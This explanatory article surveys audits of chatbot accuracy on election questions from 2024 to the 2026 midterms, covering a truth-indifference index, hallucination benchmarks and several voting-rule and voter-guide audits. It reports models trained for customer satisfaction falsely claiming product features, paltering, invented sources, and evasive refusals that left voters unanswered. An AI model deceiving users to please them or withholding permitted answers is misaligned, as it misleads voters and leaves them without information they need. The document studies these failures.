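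The Glasgow paper's definition of bullshit is hard to use in an audit. If a language model is designed without regard for truth, then all its answers are bullshit, including the correct ones. But Jang and colleagues list bullshit as one of several harms, alongside inaccuracy and omission, which makes sense only if some answers are bullshit and others aren't. They need a narrower definition, such as an answer that cites a made-up source.

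### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang and colleagues made the idea measurable by comparing what a model asserts with the probability it assigns to the same statement. They treat that probability as the model's "belief", which lets them avoid the question of whether a machine really has beliefs. To obtain it, they put the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of the first fragment of its reply. Their Bullshit Index is:

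BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs, which range from 0 to 1, and its explicit claims, which count as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".

A model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements about voting in one state. If it asserts the first two and denies the last two, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the other two, its claims have no relation to its probabilities, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the two likely statements and asserts the two unlikely ones, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01. The model in this last case is lying consistently, and its low score fits Frankfurt's view that a liar's claims depend on what he believes is true.

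The team also sorted answers into four main categories: weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance, and an unverified claim is a confident assertion without support. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. It is similar to what Jang and colleagues call omission, though an omission need not be strategic.

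Liang and colleagues tested the effect of training on human feedback with an imaginary shop, where a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, was told that it lacked it, or was given no information either way. The researchers compared a small Llama model before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the information was missing, the original model claimed 20.9 percent of the time that the product had the feature, and the retrained model did so 84.5 percent of the time. When the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

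The index rose by about 0.29 on its scale of 0 to 1. The retrained model's probabilities still largely reflected the facts, but its claims no longer followed them. Evaluators liked the answers better and gave more than 80 percent of them the top satisfaction rating.

These results are less striking for election answers than for sales. The models were small, the training rewarded pleasing a shopper, and the increases were much lower on political prompts. Paltering, for instance, rose by 57.8 percent in the shopping tests and by 4.1 percent on political questions. The experiment does show that training can change how closely a model's claims match its own probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all chatbots are equally indifferent to truth by design.

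The categories also depend on who applies them. Liang and colleagues used another OpenAI model as the grader and checked its judgments against those of 1,500 participants across two studies. The participants barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for larger groups, where 0 is chance. The grader matched the majority view 70 to 90 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time when at least 80 percent of participants agreed. Clear cases of bullshit are therefore easy to recognize, but counts that include borderline cases should be treated with caution.

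### How often leading models guess in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing with 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and abstains on one has a rate of 90 percent, while a model that gets 50 right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 10 percent.

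Models differ widely in how often they guess. In fall 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. OpenAI's models have guessed far more often, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. That drop supports the idea that developers can train a model to guess less. The September figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with Gemini's.

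The firm's scores also show how much a ranking depends on the penalty for mistakes. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so about 22 percent of its answers were wrong and its guessing rate was roughly 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and a similar calculation gives about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. The last column applies the 3-point penalty from the earlier example.

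| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with 1-point penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 59 | 54 | about 45 |

Claude scores best if wrong answers aren't penalized, but Gemini leads by a wide margin if the penalty is heavy. Claude might abstain more often if its instructions announced the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, so the last column applies only to its answers under the existing instructions.

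Some rankings now take guessing into account. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's general index gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5 percent to avoiding wrong answers. But announcements of results still emphasize accuracy. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed factual knowledge among the model's strengths because only Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher on accuracy.

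None of the test's fields is devoted to elections, and a low guessing rate would protect voters from only some errors. A model that abstains when its probabilities are spread over several dates may still give the last election's deadline with high confidence, because every page about the deadline in its training text gave that date.

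## Did other tests in 2024 find the same?

Several other groups tested chatbots on election questions in 2024, and most also found frequent errors. The share of faulty answers ranged from under a fifth to more than 60 percent, depending on the product, the questions and the grading. Companies have since replaced those models, so the results show what voters could get from AI in 2024 but are weak evidence about current chatbots.

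### Election officials grade five models

In January 2024, AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gathered more than 40 people to test Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The testers included state and local election officials from both parties, AI researchers and journalists. They asked the models 26 questions that a voter might have. Teams of two to six people read the answers on a shared screen, checked the facts and voted on each possible fault. An answer counted as faulty if more than half of the team voted that it was.

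The teams rated about half of the 130 answers inaccurate, 40 percent harmful, 39 percent incomplete and 13 percent biased. An answer could have several faults. "Harmful" included anything that might interfere with a person's rights, such as a wrong statement about who may vote. GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its rate of inaccurate answers was 19 percent, compared with nearly half for Claude and more than 60 percent for each of the other three.

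None of the five models, including GPT-4, correctly answered the question about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas. Claude suggested that it was up to the poll workers, although Texas law clearly forbids the hat if Donald Trump is on the ballot.

All five also gave wrong answers about how to register in Nevada. Four of them left out same-day registration and gave a cutoff weeks before the election. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, who was one of the testers, pointed out that someone who asked close to election day and believed the answer would not have voted. Old training data can't fully explain this mistake, because Nevada introduced same-day registration in 2019 and GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021.

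GPT-4 did best on questions about where to vote in a particular ZIP code, mainly because it sent people to the county's website instead of naming a polling place. Gemini often listed specific addresses, many of them wrong or out of date. For one ZIP code in a majority-Black part of North Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no such voting precinct existed, and every grader on the team rated that answer harmful.

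The test was small, as the organizers acknowledged. GPT-4's 19 percent error rate comes from 5 inaccurate answers out of 26. The questions weren't a random sample of what voters ask, but even if they had been, the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9 to 38 percent. The graders could also see which model had written each answer, and they often disagreed. A majority rated 51 percent of the answers inaccurate, while 63 percent were rated inaccurate by at least one grader.

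### Questions from voters with disabilities

The rules on voting with a disability vary even more from state to state. For example, thirteen states let some voters with disabilities return a ballot electronically, by email in some states and by fax or an online portal in others. Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper (2024), in *Generating Confusion*, tested five models on this subject for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy group. On July 18, 2024, they put 77 prompts to GPT-4, Llama 2, Mixtral and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. At least one election expert and one expert on disability and technology reviewed each answer.

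They found at least one fault in 61 percent of the answers. More than a third contained incorrect information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting. These figures exclude prompts in which the testers posed as people trying to misuse the chatbot. ChatGPT wrongly said that Louisiana doesn't provide electronic absentee ballots, although voters with disabilities there can receive one by email. Llama said officials must provide curbside voting on request, in which poll workers bring a ballot to the voter's car, but only 27 states and Washington, DC, require or even allow it. Llama's mistake may do more damage, because a voter might discover it only on election day.

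Every model also made something up at least once. Mixtral cited a "Military Postal Voting Act" that doesn't exist, and Gemini recommended a nonexistent organization called Disability Rights Utah. When asked for authoritative sources, the models gave incorrect information in almost half of their answers. That weakens the common advice to use a chatbot only as a starting point for finding better sources.

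Gemini had the lowest rate of incorrect information, at 26 percent, compared with 35 percent for ChatGPT, 40 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Mixtral. (Llama's rate was 59 percent, but it answered only 22 prompts because of a software problem.) Gemini also gave no substantive reply 49 percent of the time. If all its errors were in the other 51 percent, about half of its substantive replies contained incorrect information. So its low error rate probably reflects how seldom it answered, and doesn't show that its answers about voting were more accurate.

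Linzer and colleagues counted evasion as a fault because it leaves the voter without an answer, but they acknowledged that a misleading answer can be worse. A refusal is less of a problem if it sends the voter to the right election office.

### Were the testers using the right product?

Both tests reached the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which software developers use to build models into their own products. A Meta spokesperson told AI Democracy Projects that this made its analysis "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI chatbot, while Llama 2 was for developers. He said that when Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, most replies directed people to official sources. Google also objected that the testers had reached Gemini through a third-party service instead of its consumer app.

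The objection is partly right. Llama 2's failure rate can't be taken as Meta AI's, and a test through an API can miss safeguards that a company adds to its app. Anthropic, for instance, was about to test a pop-up directing Claude's users to a voting information site, and it confirmed that the pop-up wouldn't appear through the API. But "meaningless" is too strong, because other companies' apps and websites use these APIs, so a voter could get an answer from Llama 2 without knowing it.

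Testing the consumer products is a better way to settle the question. The Reuters Institute did this in Britain with three chatbots in their default settings. Of its 100 questions, 45 were about voting and procedure, 48 were about claims that fact-checkers had examined, and 7 were about policy. The researchers first compared their grading on a sample, and then one of them graded all 300 responses.

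ChatGPT-4o was correct 78 percent of the time and Perplexity 83 percent. Gemini answered only 10 of the 100 questions, and it got two of those wrong and one partly wrong. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity did better than chatbots did in most of the American tests, but some of their mistakes were serious. ChatGPT-4o named Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, although he had resigned in May. When the researchers asked Perplexity for the candidates in one Welsh constituency, it got only one name right.

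These chatbots had some advantages over the models in the American tests. ChatGPT-4o gave sources for 70 of its answers and Perplexity for 99, and both cited news sites most often. A model reached through an API in mid-2024 usually had to answer without searching the web. British elections also have more uniform rules than American ones, and British fact-checkers had already published answers to nearly half of the questions. So the test confirms that chatbots made election errors outside the United States, but it can't show how often ChatGPT-4o would have been right about Nevada or Texas.

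### The same rumors in ChatGPT and Copilot

On November 4, 2024, and on election day, November 5, Proof News tested how five consumer products handled five false rumors, including that Kentucky's voting machines wouldn't let people select Trump's name and that Haitian migrants were voting illegally in two Georgia counties. The reporters checked whether each product clearly debunked the rumor or refused to respond.

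ChatGPT responded to all five rumors but didn't clearly debunk any of them. Perplexity debunked all five, Meta AI debunked four, and Google's AI Overview didn't respond to any. Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, debunked four and declined to answer about the fifth. About the Georgia rumor, ChatGPT wrote that the claim "would require thorough investigation by election officials and law enforcement." Copilot replied that the rumor was false, explained that Russian influence actors had made a video supporting it, and linked to news articles.

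The contrast between ChatGPT and Copilot points to product design, because the company that builds a chatbot decides when it searches the web, which sources it uses and how it handles doubtful claims. Search probably explains the difference on the Georgia rumor, since a model couldn't have learned about a recent video from older training text. But search can't explain why ChatGPT didn't reject the rumor that a high return rate for absentee ballots in Detroit was evidence of fraud, because a chatbot doesn't need recent news to explain why that doesn't follow.

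This wasn't a controlled experiment, however. Copilot and the free version of ChatGPT may have used different OpenAI models, and five rumors are too few for a reliable ranking. The choice of rumors may also have favored Copilot, because Proof News took them from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and already had a relationship with Microsoft.

The wording may have worsened ChatGPT's answers too. The reporters entered the rumors as statements, and its response to the Kentucky rumor was a request for more details. In the British test, where many of the questions ended with "Is this true?", ChatGPT-4o generally refuted false claims directly. But voters don't always phrase a rumor as a question, so a product that handles rumors only in that form still has a weakness.

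Earlier results also suggest that design matters. *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates*, published by Proof News in September 2024, tested five models with false claims, most of them about Kamala Harris. The models, which included GPT-4, gave clear and correct answers 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's technology was therefore not always as noncommittal as ChatGPT was in November.

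In a 2023 European study that Linzer and colleagues cite, Copilot gave wrong answers to a third of basic questions about recent German and Swiss elections. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study of chatbots before Germany's 2024 state elections, credits the group's research with substantially improving Copilot's election safeguards in German. AlgorithmWatch is assessing its own work here, but its account suggests that a company can fix some problems once outsiders document them.

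### Twelve models, asked almost every day

The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, the largest test of 2024, collected more than 16 million answers to track how models changed. It didn't grade the answers as right or wrong. Researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote 573 questions, asked each in 22 ways, and used the resulting 12,606 prompts from July 23 to November 12. They accessed nine of the 12 models through the makers' APIs and made the other three by connecting existing models to Google search.

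To measure change, the team used a program that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each answer with the average of the model's answers to the same prompt over the whole period:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the list for one answer and v is the average list. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, which means they have nothing in common on this measure.

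The distances sometimes jumped on a particular day and stayed at a new level. GPT-4o's jump on October 2 coincided with a switch to a newer version. Several Claude and GPT models jumped on September 3, and the researchers found no clear reason. The changes in wording were often small. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would explain that it couldn't accurately predict how men and women would vote, and afterwards it tended to begin such answers with an apology. Some other jumps occurred because the team cut off long answers to save money.

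The models' descriptions of the candidates also changed during the campaign. The team asked the models which candidate best fitted words such as "competent" or "charismatic", and compared the answers from before and after Harris's nomination on August 5. MIT CSAIL reports that President Biden's scores fell on nearly every trait except "incompetent". Harris gained most of the share he lost on "charismatic" and "compassionate", while Trump gained most of the share he lost on "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers don't claim that the nomination caused these shifts. Most of the models had no web access and so couldn't have had information about it, and changes made by the companies may partly explain the shifts.

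### Stated identity and safeguards

Some of the 22 versions of each question began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". These statements changed the answers of every model in the team's main comparison to some degree. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most and GPT-4's generally least, while GPT-4o's were especially sensitive to party. When a self-described Democrat asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began with Democratic support for wider access and affordability. For a Republican, it emphasized less government involvement, lower costs and more consumer choice. Both answers covered similar ground, but they could give voters different impressions of what the debate was about.

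Answers to questions about the election process varied less than answers to questions about the candidates. That is reassuring for someone asking when the election is, although a consistent answer can still be wrong. The researchers acknowledged that the statements of party were artificial. People rarely announce their party before asking a question, and in everyday use a chatbot may infer it from earlier conversations instead.

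Safeguards worked best against direct questions. Many models refused to predict who would win, but they would estimate how different groups of voters would answer an exit poll, and the team used those estimates to work out an implied forecast. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of Harris voters, 30 percent of Trump voters and 42 percent of all voters will choose a certain answer. If h is Harris's share of the vote and there are only two candidates, then:

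60h + 30(1 − h) = 42

So h is 0.4, and the model has implicitly given Harris 40 percent of the vote and Trump 60 percent.

The longitudinal study used the same method but included Biden as a third candidate because some models had no information about his withdrawal. GPT-4o's implied forecasts were contradictory. Those based on exit-poll questions about education and immigration favored Harris, while those based on questions about how well the federal government was working favored Trump. For some questions, no combination of the candidates' voters could produce the model's figure for all voters. The refusals therefore didn't stop models from giving election estimates in another form, but those estimates weren't reliable predictions.

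Safeguards also varied by topic and product. On the candidate questions, for every trait, the models avoided naming anyone more than 40 percent of the time, and they did so more often for "incompetent" or "ethical" than for "popular". Perplexity's model declined least often. The team couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a deliberate rule or from general safety training.

### How the results compare with the UMass study

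OpenAI's models appear in all of the graded tests, and their results differ widely:

| Test | What the testers used | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, January | GPT-4 through the API | 26 about US voting | Misleading or untrue information, by majority vote | 19% |
| Reuters Institute, June and July | ChatGPT-4o chatbot | 100 about the UK election | Main answer wrong or only partly correct | about 22% |
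| Linzer and colleagues, July | GPT-4 through the API | 77 about voting with a disability | Any incorrect information, even a broken link | 35% |
| Proof News, November | Free version of ChatGPT | 5 false rumors | No clear debunking | 5 of 5 |

In another study, published in June 2024, Linzer and colleagues reported that ChatGPT and Gemini gave wrong answers to 27 percent of 216 questions about the election and the candidates, which is within this range.

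Much of the spread comes from how the answers were graded. The Reuters Institute ignored small mistakes if the main answer was correct, while Linzer and colleagues counted incorrect information of any size. Slightly more than a third of the answers they collected contained incorrect information, but 61 percent had a fault once they also counted omissions, evasion and answers too long or badly organized to be useful.

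Jang and colleagues used a similarly broad standard in the UMass study, counting omissions and hedging as well as inaccuracies. Their verdict that ChatGPT "largely failed" is therefore compatible with tests in which most of its answers were factually correct. The other tests also support their concern about omissions. In January, GPT-4 was much more accurate than its rivals but left out important information about as often.

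The evidence on hedging is less consistent. ChatGPT hedged on all five rumors in November, which fits the UMass findings, but the British researchers found few evasive answers from ChatGPT-4o. The UMass team tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and asked about a different country's politics, and the version the British researchers tested could cite current news. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. To separate their effects, researchers would have had to ask both models the same questions, with and without web search, while both were still in use.

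## Were chatbots more accurate in the 2026 midterms?

The best chatbots were probably more accurate in 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of English questions about voting. In the January 2024 test by AI Democracy Projects, GPT-4 had made factual errors in 19 percent of its answers, not counting omissions. But several other leading chatbots did much worse than GPT-5.5 in 2026, and chatbots often failed when people asked who would be on their ballot. Auditors' published failure rates for the midterms range from 0 to 90 percent, largely because the auditors asked different questions and defined failure differently.

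### Voting rules

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) ran the most detailed test of chatbots' answers about voting rules. In June 2026 it put 2,400 prompts to six free-to-use models: GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.3, Meta's Muse Spark and V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about disputed or false claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available.

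Before grading, the team used official sources to compile a full answer to each ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible faults in the responses, and seven analysts decided the grades. An answer had to be accurate, specific and complete to pass, and 71 percent of the English answers passed. Another 16 percent had the main fact right but were unclear or left something out, 6 percent gave outdated rules, and 6 percent were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 passed most often, followed closely by Gemini at 84 percent. The other four models passed between 61 and 66 percent of the time.

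Many of the errors involved rules that had changed recently. Arizona lets voters fix a mail ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file after election day. In 2026 they had five calendar days, until Sunday, November 8, but every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days, which would have ended on Tuesday, November 10. In Minnesota, any adult US citizen has been allowed to witness an absentee ballot since 2024, but models often wrote that the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

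Searching the web seems to have helped. Answers that cited no sources, which were probably written without a search, were complete only about a third of the time. But search didn't prevent the Arizona error, and ISD suspects that the current rule was hard to find online. Citing a larger share of official sources didn't clearly make a model more accurate either. The two best models were GPT-5.5, which took 95 percent of its citations from government websites, and Gemini, which took only 38 percent.

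Broader questions also got less complete answers. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits of identification, but officials will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only 4 explained that the signature was enough. An audit of narrow questions would therefore have given these models a better score, although a voter who has never heard of the four digits can only ask the broad question.

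ISD picked states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or election controversies, so its 29 percent failure rate isn't an estimate for the whole country. It also accessed every model except Meta's through an API, and the companies' own apps may have had extra safeguards.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported a second audit, conducted closer to the election. Innovating for the Public Good, the democracy research group Gardner founded, commissioned Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, to monitor ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google search. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governor. It took its main questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble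 real searches more than most audits' questions do.

In a sample from October, 13.9 percent of the answers to voting-logistics questions contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9 percent could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its voting answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7 percent. Gardner's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample or the grading procedure, so these figures warrant more caution than ISD's.

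Still, the two audits found similar error rates when they counted the same thing. ISD rated 12 percent of its English answers outdated or inaccurate, close to the other audit's 13.9 percent, though it tested different products in different states four months earlier. In both audits, ChatGPT or its underlying model did much better than Claude. Overall, about one in eight answers about voting rules seems to have contained a false statement in 2026, with large differences between products.

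### Answers in Spanish

Every model in ISD's test did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped only to 82 percent, while DeepSeek fell to 40 and Muse Spark to 38. About 64 percent of the decline came from incomplete or unclear answers, but the share of outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12 percent to 18 percent. One of the weakest results was on a very common question, whether people can vote by mail in a given state. Only 42 percent of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English.

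Innovating for the Public Good also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Gardner reports that 32 percent of the Spanish answers about voting were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. When a Spanish answer cited an official source, the link led to a page in Spanish only 15 percent of the time, so a voter who reads only Spanish would have trouble checking most of these answers.

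Fifty-five percent of the Spanish answers passed, but Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, wrote that 55 percent contained inaccurate or incomplete information. Greenwood also quotes ISD's conclusion that people who don't pay for premium models are more likely to get incomplete or inaccurate guidance. ISD did find that models with a lower cost per question gave less complete answers, but it tested only default models that anyone could use for free. The conclusion may well be right, but confirming it would require testing the paid versions.

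### False claims about fraud

The models did best on the leading questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91 percent of the English answers and 89 percent of the Spanish ones, and supported it in 1 to 2 percent. Muse Spark was noncommittal in 22 percent of its English answers and Gemini in 18 percent. The other four models were noncommittal at most 4 percent of the time.

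In November 2024, by contrast, ChatGPT failed to clearly debunk any of the five rumors that Proof News gave it. But Proof News's test was harder, because it used rumors that were circulating that week, while ISD mostly used claims that journalists had been checking for years. ISD warns that its results may not apply to new or very local rumors.

A language model graded these answers, and analysts who checked a 5 percent sample of its grades found them between 92 and 100 percent accurate. Deciding when an answer should be firm is harder. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. But the state threw out the result of a 2018 congressional race because of illegal ballot collection, so some qualification might have been accurate.

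### Who is on the ballot?

Most voting rules apply across a state, but the list of candidates depends on the voter's address. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six popular chatbots wrote guides for addresses in every US county. The reporters analyzed more than 3,000 guides, and there are about 3,100 counties, so each address probably went to only one chatbot. Part of the difference between chatbots may therefore come from the addresses they got.

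Some guides included races or candidates that didn't exist. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. For an address in Maryland, Google's AI Mode named the wrong district and said Representative Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" before naming two candidates in a Wyoming Senate race, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction.

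The reporters also checked whether each guide put the address in the right congressional district. The chatbots named no district in 48 percent of cases. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so about 11 percent of all guides named the wrong district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were each wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, mainly because they usually didn't name a district.

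*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports "a nearly 48-percent error rate" under its headline. That phrase counts missing districts as wrong ones, although the article describes the result correctly further down. Leaving out the district is a serious omission if the voter has to guess it, but it may be the best a chatbot can do if it sends the voter to the state's own lookup tool. The chatbots usually included a warning or a pointer to such a tool, though often below hundreds of words of confident and partly incorrect detail.

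Candidate lists were also a weakness earlier in the year. In January and February 2026, States United found that ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. Arizona was especially difficult, with at least nine candidates and filing still under way. The ballots were final by late October, so unfinished filing can't explain the Post's results. Redrawn districts may explain some of them. Several states, including Texas and California, had changed their congressional maps since 2024, and an old web page would put some of their voters in the wrong district.

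Bad web pages caused some errors. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district, citing a small site that had made the same mistake and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner told the Post he was "just a guy with a laptop" and corrected the page. Professional sources could mislead chatbots too. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) traces numbers from a firm called Wedgewood Polls into AI answers about 15 races. Wedgewood admitted on October 20 that it had fabricated survey data, but major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had already picked up its results. A chatbot that searched well and quoted accurately could still have repeated the fake polls.

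### How the companies replied

Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of the errors and had paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. It said Alexa is supposed to answer election questions using established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, rather than AI-generated databases. Microsoft said it would look into Copilot's results. Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, which also has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity.

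OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies them with voting rules. OpenAI added that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT's search feature shows its sources so people can judge them. Google told the reporters that AI Mode automatically checks its claims against trusted data, though this check evidently failed for the Maryland address. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI didn't reply.

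The Democracy Works data should help with questions about rules. Democracy Works says it continuously monitors changes to election information, including new congressional maps and emergency changes to polling places. But Schaul and Duncan found significant errors in the guides despite the partnerships. A model with access to reliable data may not use it for every line of a long answer. ISD's test can't establish how much the data improved answers about rules, because it took place in June and may not fully reflect the partnerships.

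### Why so many guides contain an error

A voter guide is much longer than an answer about a deadline, and each candidate, office and date in it is another chance to be wrong. Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being false, and a guide contains n claims whose errors are independent of one another. The probability that the guide contains at least one error is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot has a 5 percent chance of error on each claim, a guide with 12 claims has about a 46 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹²). For 95 percent of such guides to be free of errors, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.4 percent.

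Real errors aren't independent. If a chatbot picks the wrong congressional district, the House candidates it lists will probably be wrong as well. When errors cluster, fewer guides contain any, but those that do contain more. With 5 percent of claims wrong, as before, the share of guides with an error could be as low as 5 percent, if all 12 claims always failed together, or as high as 60 percent, if no guide ever contained more than one error. Readers of an audit therefore need both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of guides that contain an error, since they can't work out one from the other.

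### How one year's audits got rates from 0 to 90 percent

The highest figure comes from Forum AI, which evaluates AI models with the help of experts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, reports more than 12,500 graded responses. Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error. Most of the failures were therefore for bias or sourcing, which depend much more on the grader's judgment than factual errors do.

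The lowest error rate comes from States United, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers twice. In September and October 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a verifiable error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no verifiable errors in either product's answers.

ChatGPT's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If its error rate had stayed at 8.2 percent, the probability of even 100 independent answers without an error would have been 0.918¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. But the test had also changed, from six states to three. And around February 2, Google began replacing many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links. These lists can't contain a wrong deadline, so part of Google's perfect score came from giving voters less information.

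The audits are easier to compare when the type of question and the definition of failure are side by side:

| Audit | What it asked about | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | Common voter questions | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| States United, ChatGPT only | Who is running for governor | A missing candidate | 89% |
| ISD, June, English | Voting rules in ten states | An outdated or inaccurate statement | 12% |
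| ISD, same answers | Voting rules in ten states | Any fault, including omission | 29% |
| Gardner, October | Voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate statement | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | The congressional district, if the guide named one | The wrong district | 22% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | Elections in the news | A factual error | about 36% |
| Bloomberg Government, same answers | Elections in the news | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

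States United's error rate for ChatGPT over the same weeks ranges from 0 to 89 percent, depending on whether omitting candidates counts as an error. ChatGPT's answers contained no factual errors because the candidates it named were real, but it left some out. The failure rate ISD found more than doubles when omissions count, and Forum AI's rises two and a half times when bias and sourcing problems count. In these cases, how a study defines an error affects the results more than any difference between chatbots.

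The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Innovating for the Public Good found at least one clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers across all its questions, which ranged from candidates' policies to projected winners. Its figure for voting logistics was 13.9 percent, under a slightly different definition that includes outdated facts. A description of a candidate's platform also offers fewer opportunities for a clear error than a list of deadlines does.

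### The same question from different people

All of these audits rely on people getting comparable answers to the same question, which ChatGPT's memory feature makes less certain. To measure the feature's effect, Tameez and colleagues at Princeton ran a field audit, in which ordinary users ask the questions in their own accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

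The participants installed a browser extension that sent a set of political questions through their own accounts. Some were about where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, and one was about whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The participants had already told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

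The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT seldom gives the same answer twice, even to the same person. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated each answer from −3, favoring the Democratic side, to +3, favoring the Republican side. They didn't know which answers were personalized. The researchers could then subtract ordinary variation from the effect of memory:

effect = average gap (memory on vs. off) − average gap (off vs. off)

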